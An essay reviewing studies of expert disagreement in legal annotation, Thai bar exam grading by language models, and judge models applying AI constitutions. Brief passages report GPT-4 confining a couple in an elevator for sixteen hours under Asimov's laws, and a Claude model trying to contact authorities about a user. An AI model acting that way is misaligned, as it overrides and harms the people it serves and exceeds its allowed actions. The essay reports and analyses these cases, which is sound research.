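Article 2274 of the French Civil Code presumes that people act in good faith. A court applies this rule when it says that a tenant's growing debt does not prove bad faith, but a lawyer who searches for "2274" will not find the passage if it doesn't cite the article. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing whether software can find such passages. Each item pairs a passage of one or two sentences with an article, and the task is to decide whether the court applies that article implicitly.

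A search program matched passages from lower-court decisions with articles of similar meaning. OpenAI's o3 then judged 40,566 of these pairs, under instructions to answer "no" in case of any doubt, and accepted 4,206. One researcher chose 1,015 of the accepted pairs to cover as many articles as possible. Each pair labelled "no" in the dataset is therefore one that a strong model wrongly accepted.

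Two lawyers from the research team labelled every pair:

| | Second lawyer: yes | Second lawyer: no |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First lawyer: no | 256 | 251 |

The two lawyers agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.33. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of pairs. The same lawyers also labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and agreed on 98 of them. Kappa for those pairs is zero because the first lawyer answered "no" every time, so the agreement expected by chance is also 98%.

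A third lawyer settled the 339 disputes and found an implicit application in only 25. In 147 of the others, the third lawyer thought the passage merely stated facts or reported what a party claimed. In another 61, a more specific body of law governed the case instead of the article.

One dispute of this last kind concerns article 1361, which allows a "beginning of proof in writing", together with other evidence, to replace a full written document. A court used that phrase to describe a copy of a credit agreement. The second lawyer took this as an application of the article. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own rules of proof, and the third sided with the first. All three could see the court's words, but they disagreed about which law the court was relying on, which is itself a legal question.

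The third lawyer sided with the first in 73.5% of the disputes, which Floro and colleagues take as a sign that the first lawyer read more restrictively than the second. The third was stricter than both. Answering "no" to every dispute would have matched the first lawyer's answer in 75.5% of them. All but 25 of the pairs counted as implicit applications had a "yes" from both of the original lawyers.

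### Whether models fail where lawyers disagree

The study's best system combines four text models and learns from the final labels, and the researchers always tested it on decisions it had not trained on. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the study's counts:

| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes when the label was no | 21 of 251 (8.4%) | 45 of 314 (14.3%) |
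| Said no when the label was yes | 161 of 425 (37.9%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 71% |

The claim in the paper's title is based mainly on the first row. The system raised false alarms more often on disputed pairs, as did most of the other models in the study. The paper also stresses that two thirds of the false alarms fell on disputed pairs. But those pairs make up 56% of the pairs labelled "no", so more than half of the false alarms would be expected there by chance.

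The system's plain accuracy was higher on the disputed pairs. Nearly all of them are labelled "no", and the system tended to answer "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 93% on them. Balanced accuracy was lower on these pairs, but it gives half its weight to only 25 of them.

The study also finds that the system was overconfident on disputed pairs. When it gave "yes" a probability between 80% and 90%, the label was "yes" for 98% of agreed pairs but only 38% of disputed ones. However, on every disputed pair, one of the first two lawyers had answered "yes" and the other "no", and the third then answered "no" to 93% of them. Judging by the published ranges, the system's average probability of "yes" on these pairs was roughly 37%, which is closer to the first two lawyers' 50% than to the third's 7%. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from the third lawyer's strictness.

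Floro and colleagues also tested ten open language models without training them on the task, and compared their answers with each lawyer's labels as well as the final ones. The table shows three of them, along with a calculated row for a program that always answers "yes":

| Model | Answers "yes" | Accuracy, final labels | Accuracy, first lawyer | Accuracy, second lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 65% | 59% | 47% |
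| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94% | 49% | 54% | 69% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

Llama was the most accurate of the ten models against the final labels and the least accurate against the second lawyer's. Gemma was the most accurate against the second lawyer's labels, but only because both it and the lawyer often said "yes", and it barely beat a program that always says "yes". On a correlation measure that allows for how often each side says "yes", Qwen came first under all three sets of labels. A team that reported only accuracy could have recommended Llama or Gemma, depending on which labels it used.

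### Turning several labels into one

Many studies that build legal datasets use a single annotator or report no agreement figure, according to a 2023 review by Braun cited in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025). Koref, Held and colleagues follow the review's recommendations in their own dataset of 272 decisions from the two Czech supreme courts, where at least two people labelled each decision.

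Their annotators marked eight types of argument in each paragraph and classified each whole decision as formalistic or not. When annotators disagreed about an argument, a more senior lawyer chose between their labels, so at least two people supported every final label. To classify whole decisions, the researchers used what Braun calls "forced agreement", in which the annotators had to discuss each disagreement and propose a solution with reasons. The senior lawyer could overrule their solution.

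Discussion works well for catching slips, such as a missed footnote. It works less well for real differences of opinion, because the more persuasive annotator may win and the final label won't show that anyone objected. A majority vote also hides the objection, but no one has to change their mind. On a yes-or-no question, having a third lawyer settle disputes between two gives the same result as a vote among three. But the third lawyer sees only the hard items, and may judge them by a different standard than if they were mixed with easy ones.

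The French study's counts show how much the choice matters. Here are the best system's scores, recalculated under five rules without changing any of its answers:

| Rule for disputed pairs | Labels that are "yes" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third lawyer decides | 450 of 1,015 | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Discard them | 425 of 676 | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| "Yes" only if both lawyers said yes | 425 of 1,015 | 76.3% | 74.3% |
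| "Yes" if either lawyer said yes | 764 of 1,015 | 54.5% | 67.0% |
| Keep both lawyers' labels | 1,189 of 2,030 | 65.4% | 68.7% |

The system was trained on the third lawyer's decisions, so it has an advantage in the first row and would probably do better in the others if it were retrained. Even so, discarding the disputes lowers its accuracy and raises its balanced accuracy, so a team could present the same change as making the test harder or easier. Discarding them also removes the pairs that would show how a model handles doubtful cases. A lawyer using the system couldn't discard these pairs, because nobody would have marked them as disputed in advance.

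In the last row, the system gets credit each time it matches one of the two lawyers. It scored 65.4%, close to the 66.6% of pairs on which the lawyers agreed. This suggests that a much higher score against these two lawyers would be hard to interpret. It doesn't show that the system is as good as a lawyer, since always answering "yes" would average 58.6%.

Another approach uses statistics to infer the true label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, trace it to a method from 1979. The method assumes that each item has one true label, *z*, and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. The probability of the labels that an item received is then:

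p(labels) = sum over each possible z of [p(z) × product over annotators of p(annotator's label | z)]

The software estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the label estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

The method cannot work with only two lawyers and yes-or-no labels, because it has to estimate five numbers (two error rates for each lawyer and the true share of "yes") from a two-by-two table that contains only three independent ones. The French disagreement could equally well mean that the second lawyer sees applications that aren't there or that the first one misses them. More annotators would solve this problem, but the method would still treat disagreement as error. In the consumer credit dispute, the lawyer in the minority may have been careful and had a defensible view of the law.

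The survey describes a shift toward keeping every label and training models to predict individual annotators' answers or the spread of those answers. This suits contested legal questions better, provided there are enough annotators to measure a spread, because with two lawyers the share choosing a given label can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so it would help to have each lawyer relabel some passages a few months later. A lawyer who changes an answer may have been careless or found the passage hard, but if two lawyers still disagree after relabelling, the difference is more likely to reflect how they read the law.

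Koref and colleagues publish every annotator's original labels along with the final ones. That seems the best policy, because other researchers can then apply whichever rule suits their question.

### Four canons and one annotator

Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, tested whether models can recognise the four classical methods, or canons, that German lawyers use to interpret statutes. The test draws on 28 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. For each item, the model sees a sentence in which the court adopts a reading of a provision and a nearby sentence that may support it, and decides whether the second sentence uses a given canon. The table shows F1 scores with prompts written by an expert:

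| Canon | What the argument relies on | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The meaning of the words | 87 | 78 | 79 | 84 |
| Systematic | Context and other provisions | 70 | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| Historical | What the lawmaker intended | 62 | 62 | 73 | 65 |
| Objective-teleological | Purpose, apart from the lawmaker's intent | 74 | 72 | 67 | 73 |

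A quarter of the items for each canon are labelled "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score 40. Gemini scored 48 on systematic arguments, which is not clearly better, since its margin of error runs from 32 to 62. The margin is wide because the test for each canon has only 30 positive items. When software rewrote the prompts to improve the results, two models' averages rose, one fell and one stayed the same.

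The canons are old, but applying them sentence by sentence takes many new rules. In one election dispute, for example, the court cites the word "redetermination" in section 46 of the electoral law, which refers to the result. The argument is systematic because the court uses the word to interpret section 37. It would be grammatical if the court were interpreting section 46 itself.

Other rules decide what counts as a reading. A reading must be abstract, meaning that it applies beyond the case at hand, although a passing "as here" is allowed. It must also determine what a specific provision covers, so a sentence that only addresses whether the provision is constitutional does not count. The court must advance the reading itself. A sentence that cites only precedents fails this requirement, but one that also cites a textbook meets it.

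Models scored between 94 and 96 on that last rule with the expert's prompt. The prompt requires them to list the sources cited in the sentence, check whether all are precedents, and ignore originality. Almost all careful readers could do this and reach the same answer. But their agreement wouldn't show that a court that cites only its own precedents has not adopted their interpretation, and Ringe acknowledges that the opposite view is not far-fetched.

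One doctoral student in law produced all the labels, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The scores measure how closely a model matches this person's application of the rules. It is unknown whether another German lawyer would match the labels better than the models do. Ringe plans to add annotators.

The Czech study suggests that further annotators would agree on some canons far more than on others. Its researchers refined their guidelines on more than 200 decisions, with examples, typical phrases and a decision chart like the one the American students used. They then measured agreement in two rounds with a version of Krippendorff's alpha:

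| Type of argument | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Case law | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Purpose | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Context and other provisions | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Annotators can usually spot an argument from case law or scholarship by its citation, without any theory of interpretation. More definitions and examples helped only a little with the last three types of argument. Koref and colleagues found good reasons for either label in most of the disputes and concluded that the problem lay in the concepts themselves.

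Models identified arguments from wording most easily in the German test, but the Czech annotators found them among the hardest to agree on. The comparison is rough because the courts, languages and measures differ. One likely reason for the difference is that the German rule is easier to apply. Under that rule, a sentence counts as grammatical interpretation as soon as part of the provision's wording is at issue, even if the sentence only quotes a phrase and the conclusion comes elsewhere. A stricter rule might fit the idea of grammatical interpretation better but produce less agreement.

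A codebook can also impose one answer to a question on which legal scholars disagree. Koref and colleagues count arguments from a law's history as non-formalistic, in line with American studies and most writing on their region. They note that German lawyers might call the same arguments formalistic, because such arguments tie the judge to what the lawmaker intended. A German team could adopt the opposite rule, train its annotators just as carefully and report the same kappa. Scored against the German labels, a model that followed the Czech codebook perfectly would get every one of those arguments wrong.

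## Bar examiners grading essays in Thailand

A law examiner could give marks for the reasoning behind an answer such as "Often yes, but not always", which would earn nothing under a yes-or-no scoring rule. Exam essays need a grader because an essay can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning, or the wrong one despite good arguments. Counting the words an essay shares with a reference answer doesn't help much, since two lawyers can make the same argument in different words.

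A rubric sets out what earns marks. Experts apply it to a sample of answers, and their marks become the ground truth. Because expert grading is slow and expensive, researchers look for a language model whose marks agree with the experts' and have it grade the remaining answers.

Experts also disagree with one another. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which many examiners marked the same German law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model graders disagree in the same way as human graders.

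### Eight models among the candidates

The Thai bar exam, which qualifies people for legal practice, consists of essay questions marked out of 10. In the first phase of the study, 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the exam sat a mock paper of three questions on partnership and company law. Eight language models answered the same questions without search or other tools. The researchers put the models' answers into the same kind of booklet as the human candidates' and did not tell the examiners that any candidate was a model.

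Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers before anyone took the exam, so no language model could have seen them in training. Examiner A marked all 50 answers to the first question, Examiner B marked those to the second, and Examiner C marked those to the third.

The models averaged 13.1 marks out of 30 and the people 12.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one mark below the best person. Fifteen of the 42 people reached the usual pass mark of 15. The paper says that two of the models did too, but its table shows three, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. On these figures the models were about as good as the people, though eight models and three questions are too few for a firm comparison. The essays varied in quality and few were easy to grade, which is what matters for the second phase.

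### A rubric with two axes

The examiners used the Bar Council's official regulation, which combines the correctness of the final answer with the quality of the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Marks if the final answer is right | Marks if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no such category |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no such category |

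Examiners use the model answer to determine whether a conclusion is right, but the regulation doesn't define "acceptable" or "good" reasoning. They usually manage without a definition because the model answer shows which sections of the code matter. The regulation also has no rule for a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing a decisive section. One examiner could treat the omission as a flaw in good reasoning and give 7 or 8 marks, while another could decide that reasoning without that section is unusable and give at most 1.

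### Twelve answers and three exceptions

In the second phase, all three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers, three from each of five candidates. Every grader had the question, the regulation, the model answer and the essay, and none saw anyone else's marks. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a candidate and a grader, so it marked three of its own answers.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which the American and Czech labelling studies also used. Applied to marks, it compares two kinds of disagreement:

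alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two examiners' marks for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. Calculated from the published marks, these are 5.97 and 9.31, so the examiners' alpha is 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) reached 0.77.

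Nearly three quarters of the examiners' observed disagreement comes from three answers, all to the second question. Without them, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.73 and the three models' to 0.79. The examiners split sharply on only these three of the five answers to that question, though the paper's summary treats all five as contested.

These figures are imprecise. Resampling the 15 answers gives a range of −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the three models. These ranges may be too narrow, because resampling treats the answers as independent. If examiner A made one decision about a missing section and applied it three times, the data contain one independent disagreement rather than three.

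The models were also fairly consistent when each graded the 15 answers three times. Claude's marks barely changed (an alpha of 0.998), while Gemini's alpha was 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro's was 0.877. The study has no such figure for the examiners, so some of the difference between examiners could be day-to-day variation in how each one grades.

The models agreed with one another partly because they shared the same materials. Their agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer.

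### One essay, with marks from 1 to 8

The second question concerns a company that sells electrical goods. Its shareholders replaced the directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. In part (a), two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. In part (b), two of the new directors ordered 20 more from another seller, and the company refused delivery, claiming these two weren't lawful directors yet. The candidate had to decide whether each seller had a claim against the company.

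Both sellers do. In part (a), section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change, but section 1023/1 prevents it from doing so against a seller who acted in good faith. One candidate got both conclusions right and explained that outsiders could not be presumed to know about an unpublished change, so the law protected the seller, but never named section 1023/1.

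This essay is the first of the three contested answers in the table:

| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A said the essay omitted the decisive provision and deserved minimal credit. Examiner B thought the provision was implicit in the essay's reasoning. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the regulation coherent and attribute the disagreement to the rubric rather than the examiners.

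That is plausible, but the published material makes A's mark hard to defend. The regulation requires examiners to mark each issue in a question separately, and the two parts were worth five marks each. The missing section matters only to part (a). Even if the answer earned nothing for part (a), "acceptable" reasoning on part (b) should have earned about half of its five marks. A found no fault with part (b) in the published comment, so a total of 1 looks too low even on the strict reading. B, who was responsible for marking this question, also accepted the omission.

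The essay may have been weaker than the lenient graders thought. Its English translation, which is supposed to preserve the citations, names only section 66, on a company's purposes, but Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro credited the essay with references to sections 1022 and 1023. Either the translation lost some citations or the models gave credit for citing sections when the candidate had only stated the ideas in them.

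The second contested answer doesn't fit the explanation neatly either. A objected that the candidate had reached the right conclusion by a wrong route. According to Claude, the answer relied on section 1023/1, while according to Gemini, it didn't name the section. So at least some of the disagreement was about what the essays contained, rather than how to apply the regulation to them.

### Twenty-six graders, mostly on one side

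The researchers averaged each model's marks for the three contested answers. They counted a model as close to B and C if its average was at least 5, and close to A if it was at most 3. Twenty-two models, both large and small and from many companies, were close to B and C. Three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano was close to A.

"Close" is a loose term here, since B and C gave these answers between 6 and 8 marks and 16 of the 26 models had averages in that range. On the first essay, the three leading models all called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between A's "unusable" and the "good" that B's and C's marks imply. They treated the omission as more serious than B and C did, but much less serious than A did.

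Some models also reached the majority's marks for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini gave all three contested answers at least 7.5, although its comments consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. It apparently gave high marks for a correct conclusion regardless of the reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three in between, gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Nano agreed with A on two of the three contested answers, but its marks for all 15 were only weakly correlated with A's (0.22).

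The paper also claims that all 29 graders agreed on the 12 uncontested answers. But the examiners' average marks for those answers ranged from 5.5 to 6.25, while the models' ranged from about 4.7 to 7.4. The 22 models close to the majority had an alpha of 0.56 on all 15 answers, well below the 0.77 of the three leading models. The models mostly treated the missing citation similarly, but they were far from interchangeable as graders.

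A higher exam score didn't make a model's grading match the majority more closely. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score of the eight models, 8 out of 30, but its grading leaned most strongly toward B and C over A. This is a reason not to choose a grader by its exam score, though with only eight models it isn't evidence that weaker candidates make better graders.

### How the majority's reading gets into later scores

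Suppose a research team has to choose between two model graders that differ only on the three contested answers, where the first gives examiner B's marks and the second gives examiner A's. Compared with the examiners' average marks, the first is off by 1.6 marks per contested answer and the second by 3.7. Compared with the middle of the three examiners' marks, the errors are 0 and 5.3. The team will pick the first grader either way, and none of that grader's scores will reflect the strict reading.

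Choosing a grader by its distance from the examiners' average mark can also favor a compromise that none of them would accept. A grader that gave all three answers a 5 would be off by less than 0.2 marks, closer than either of the other two graders, although no examiner gave any of these answers a 5.

The choice of reading could change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model always reaches the right conclusion without naming the decisive section, and another reasons well but reaches the wrong conclusion. Under B and C's reading, the first earns about 7 marks and the second 2 to 4. Under A's reading, the first earns at most 1 and scores lower than the second.

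Later tests already use graders of this kind. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on Thai court cases, using the Bar Council's rubric and model graders calibrated against human bar examiners. The best model scores 7.78 out of 10. *NitiBench+* separately reports how well the sections a model cites match those the court relied on, so readers can see missing citations even if the grader deducts too little for them.

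There is evidence of the same problem outside law. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as graders of toxic comments. The grader chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish real differences of interpretation from careless mistakes, and from cases where a rater finds two answers reasonable but is allowed to give only one.

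Asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable would help separate these cases. If examiner A had accepted both "unusable" and "good" as defensible descriptions of the refrigerator essay, the gap between 1 and 7 would be weak evidence of what the examiners believed. If A had accepted only "unusable", a benchmark could report a separate score for each reading. The Bar Council could also settle the matter by adding a sentence to the regulation, but that would choose a reading without showing that it was the right one.

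How often this happens is unknown. The evidence comes from three essays on one question, under one country's regulation, with a single examiner in the minority. That examiner, A, may represent a strict school of Thai examiners or may simply be strict individually. The examiners did not compare standards beforehand, which the researchers say is normal for this exam, and a short discussion might have resolved the disagreement. The study is good evidence that a high agreement score can hide a disagreement among experts, but weak evidence that models generally follow the majority. Testing that would require many questions on which the rubric gives no guidance, including some where most examiners are strict.

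### German essays that depart from the model solution

Under the Thai regulation, an answer with the wrong conclusion earns at most 4 marks, however good its reasoning. On a contested question, this penalizes a candidate who argues well for the other side. GPBAM, the German benchmark, is more generous, at least as described. It has 81 practice cases in public law from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state exam. The model must write a full legal opinion, and the course's own solutions average about 7,000 words. Three open models grade each opinion against the course's solution, and the middle score counts. According to Zubaer and colleagues, departures from that solution earn credit if they are legally sound.

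The graders' instructions are stricter. For full marks, an essay must cover every aspect of the reference solution in similar detail and reach the same outcome. Graders must also assume that the reference contains everything a perfect answer needs, and ignore any other point unless they are certain it is correct and relevant. An essay that argues soundly for the opposite outcome could therefore earn some credit, but not full marks.

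The three graders rank the 32 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95. Claude Opus 5 comes first with 76 points out of 100, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is second with 67. But no human examiner has graded the essays, and Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the graders can't reveal a bias they share.

To check the scale, the researchers submitted each reference solution as an essay, and all of them scored 100. Solutions to the wrong case scored 0. Neither check shows how the graders treat a sound answer that differs from the reference solution. To test that, the researchers would need a second expert to write a solution that reaches a different defensible result, and then have it graded.

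## Models applying rules written for AI systems

Companies that develop chatbots write rules for how the chatbots should behave, and other models often have to apply these rules without the reference answer that an exam grader can consult. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, the developer writes a list of short principles called a constitution. A model criticizes draft responses using a randomly chosen principle, or picks which of two responses fits the principle better. The developer trains the chatbot on the results, so the chatbot learns the principles as the judging model interpreted them.

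No court has settled what these principles mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also lack records comparable to the legislative ones that help judges read a statute. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After being told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept a couple inside who wanted to go to the lobby. It was still holding them sixteen hours later, when one of them was crying. Someone who counted imprisonment as harm would have read the same law as forbidding GPT-4 to hold them.

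### Fifty-six rules and five judges

The study tested how often models disagree about the constitution that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in 2023. The original principles ask which of two responses is better, for example which "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." The researchers turned 56 of them into commands that a single response either obeys or breaks. The experiment then had four steps:

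1. From a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, they kept English ones of moderate length and set aside 5,000 at random.
2. They gave a judge model one rule, a user's request and the chatbot's response, and asked whether the response complied, yes or no.
3. Five open models acted as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Each always chose its most probable next word.
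4. For each conversation, they measured how evenly the five answers split.

The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, and the five most divisive rules to all 5,000. Entropy measures their disagreement, as it did for the European Court's split votes, but here with base-2 logarithms, so an even split scores 1. A unanimous panel scores 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges split most often on Rule 3, in 94% of conversations, and Rule 47, in 86%. Rule 3 requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Rule 47 requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

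The judges probably weren't answering at random, although five coin tosses would also produce a split 94% of the time. When the researchers told one of the Qwen models to read Rule 3 in several different ways, its answers hardly changed. More likely, each model interpreted the rule fairly consistently, but the models' interpretations differed.

Much of the disagreement may also come from irrelevant rules. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets a good one. A judge must still decide whether the recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality, even though the two are unrelated. Under Anthropic's original wording, a judge comparing two recipes could have concluded that the principle favored neither. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this indifference and says the principles then give no meaningful guidance. He et al. criticize Constitutional AI for not checking whether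 a rule applies to the situation, but their own yes-or-no question doesn't check that either.

### Two readings of Rule 47

Suppose the user asks for a spreadsheet formula to add up a column, and the chatbot gives a correct one without comment. Whether this response complies with Rule 47 depends on how the judge reads the rule.

The study's "Narrow" instruction, modeled on textualism, tells the judge to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and not to guess at their purpose. The rule requires a response to indicate a desire. A bare formula indicates none, so it breaks the rule.

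Under the "Broad" instruction, which is modeled on purposivism, the judge must ask what a reasonable designer wanted the rule to achieve. Presumably the designer wanted to stop an AI system from pursuing its own interests at people's expense. The formula involves no such behavior, so it complies.

The broad reading is better here, partly because a chatbot that obeyed Rule 47 literally would break Rule 50 on the same list, which bars responses from implying desires or emotions. But the judges saw only one rule at a time, so they couldn't have noticed the conflict.

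To find out which way models lean by default, the researchers took the conversations where a judge's narrow and broad readings gave opposite answers and checked which one matched the judge's answer without any instruction. All five judges leaned broad on average, some more strongly than others. Broad readings dominated entirely on Rule 43, about minimizing existential risks for humanity. On Rule 31, which requires a response to be ethical and avoid toxicity, racism and sexism, most judges leaned narrow. If a developer doesn't specify how to read the rules, the model will therefore still lean toward one reading, and that lean varies by model and rule.

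Reading a rule broadly can also lead a model to do more than the words require. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss a principle that favors responses "less risky for humanity in the long run". A chatbot could take this as a reason to email the US drug regulator about a user who is faking clinical trial results. The researchers suggest that the principle may explain why, as Anthropic reported, a Claude model sometimes tried to contact the authorities about serious wrongdoing. The longer paper acknowledges that a causal link is difficult to draw.

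### Telling the judges how to read

The first remedy was to give all five judges the same interpretive instruction. The researchers tried twelve, consisting of Narrow, Broad and ten adapted from the canons that judges use to read statutes. The table gives the average entropy for the five most divisive rules:

| Rule, shortened | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
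| 3: Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 21: Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 46: Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 47: Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 54: Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, but no instruction worked best for every rule. The Broad instruction did as well as any on Rule 21 but slightly increased disagreement on Rule 54. Even the best instructions left a lot of disagreement. Average entropy for Rule 3 was still 0.55, so the judges must have split on more than half of the conversations about that rule.

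It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the legal strategies. One of the twelve is to give a repeated term the same meaning throughout. Rule 54 is a single sentence that repeats no important term, yet this instruction lowered its entropy from 0.64 to 0.50. Unlike the baseline prompt, the prompts with a strategy also included a general warning that many rules contain ambiguities for the judge to resolve. Running the judges with the warning but no strategy would show whether the warning alone has an effect.

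### Rewriting the rules

The second remedy was to change the rules. A small Qwen model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each of the twelve instructions, as if it were twelve interpreters. In the more successful version, the researchers trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original text:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original

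Seven people then compared each new wording with the old one. They gave it 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. These are the rewrites that the study presents as its best:

| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
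| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

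The entropy falls by more than 70% for every rule, but the first rewrite shows that changing what a rule requires can contribute to the fall. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so someone reading the original rule narrowly could say that the recipe breaks it. The recipe doesn't promote torture either, so every reader can approve it under the new rule. The new rule also requires less. If a user requests a description of medieval torture, a neutral account might satisfy the new rule and still fail to "discourage and oppose" anything. The paper's discussion describes this change in reverse. The score of 0.43 means that at least one of the seven people thought the meaning had changed significantly.

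The other method repeatedly prompted a model for new wordings and kept the one with the lowest entropy. It had no reward for staying close to the original, and it turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but this is presumably not what Anthropic meant by the rule.

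Another weakness of the rewriting test is that its twelve interpreters are one model following twelve instructions, so the results don't show that different models would agree more about the new rules. The rules that caused the most disagreement also differed between the two tests. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among the five that most divided the twelve interpreters, but among those on which the five separate models disagreed least. Rule 3 divided the five models most but was one of the most stable for the twelve interpreters. The researchers therefore didn't try to rewrite either of the two rules that split the five models more than 85% of the time.

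### Newer judges and longer lists

The five judges are older models, but newer models also disagree about such rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models judge responses against OpenAI's published model specification. The models reached only moderate agreement and interpreted some of the specification's principles in fundamentally different ways.

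A model's judgment on a rule can also change when it is given other rules at the same time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six newer judge models a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's specification, first one at a time and then all at once. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole list. Nearly all the significant changes were toward leniency.

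The judges' verdict on the whole list contradicted their separate verdicts in 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Some of this increase is expected, because every extra rule is another chance for a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time, at random, would flag at least one of the 57 in 44% of conversations.

Some of the leniency may be correct, since lawyers also read a provision in light of the surrounding text. A judge given Rules 47 and 50 together should be more lenient about the spreadsheet formula.

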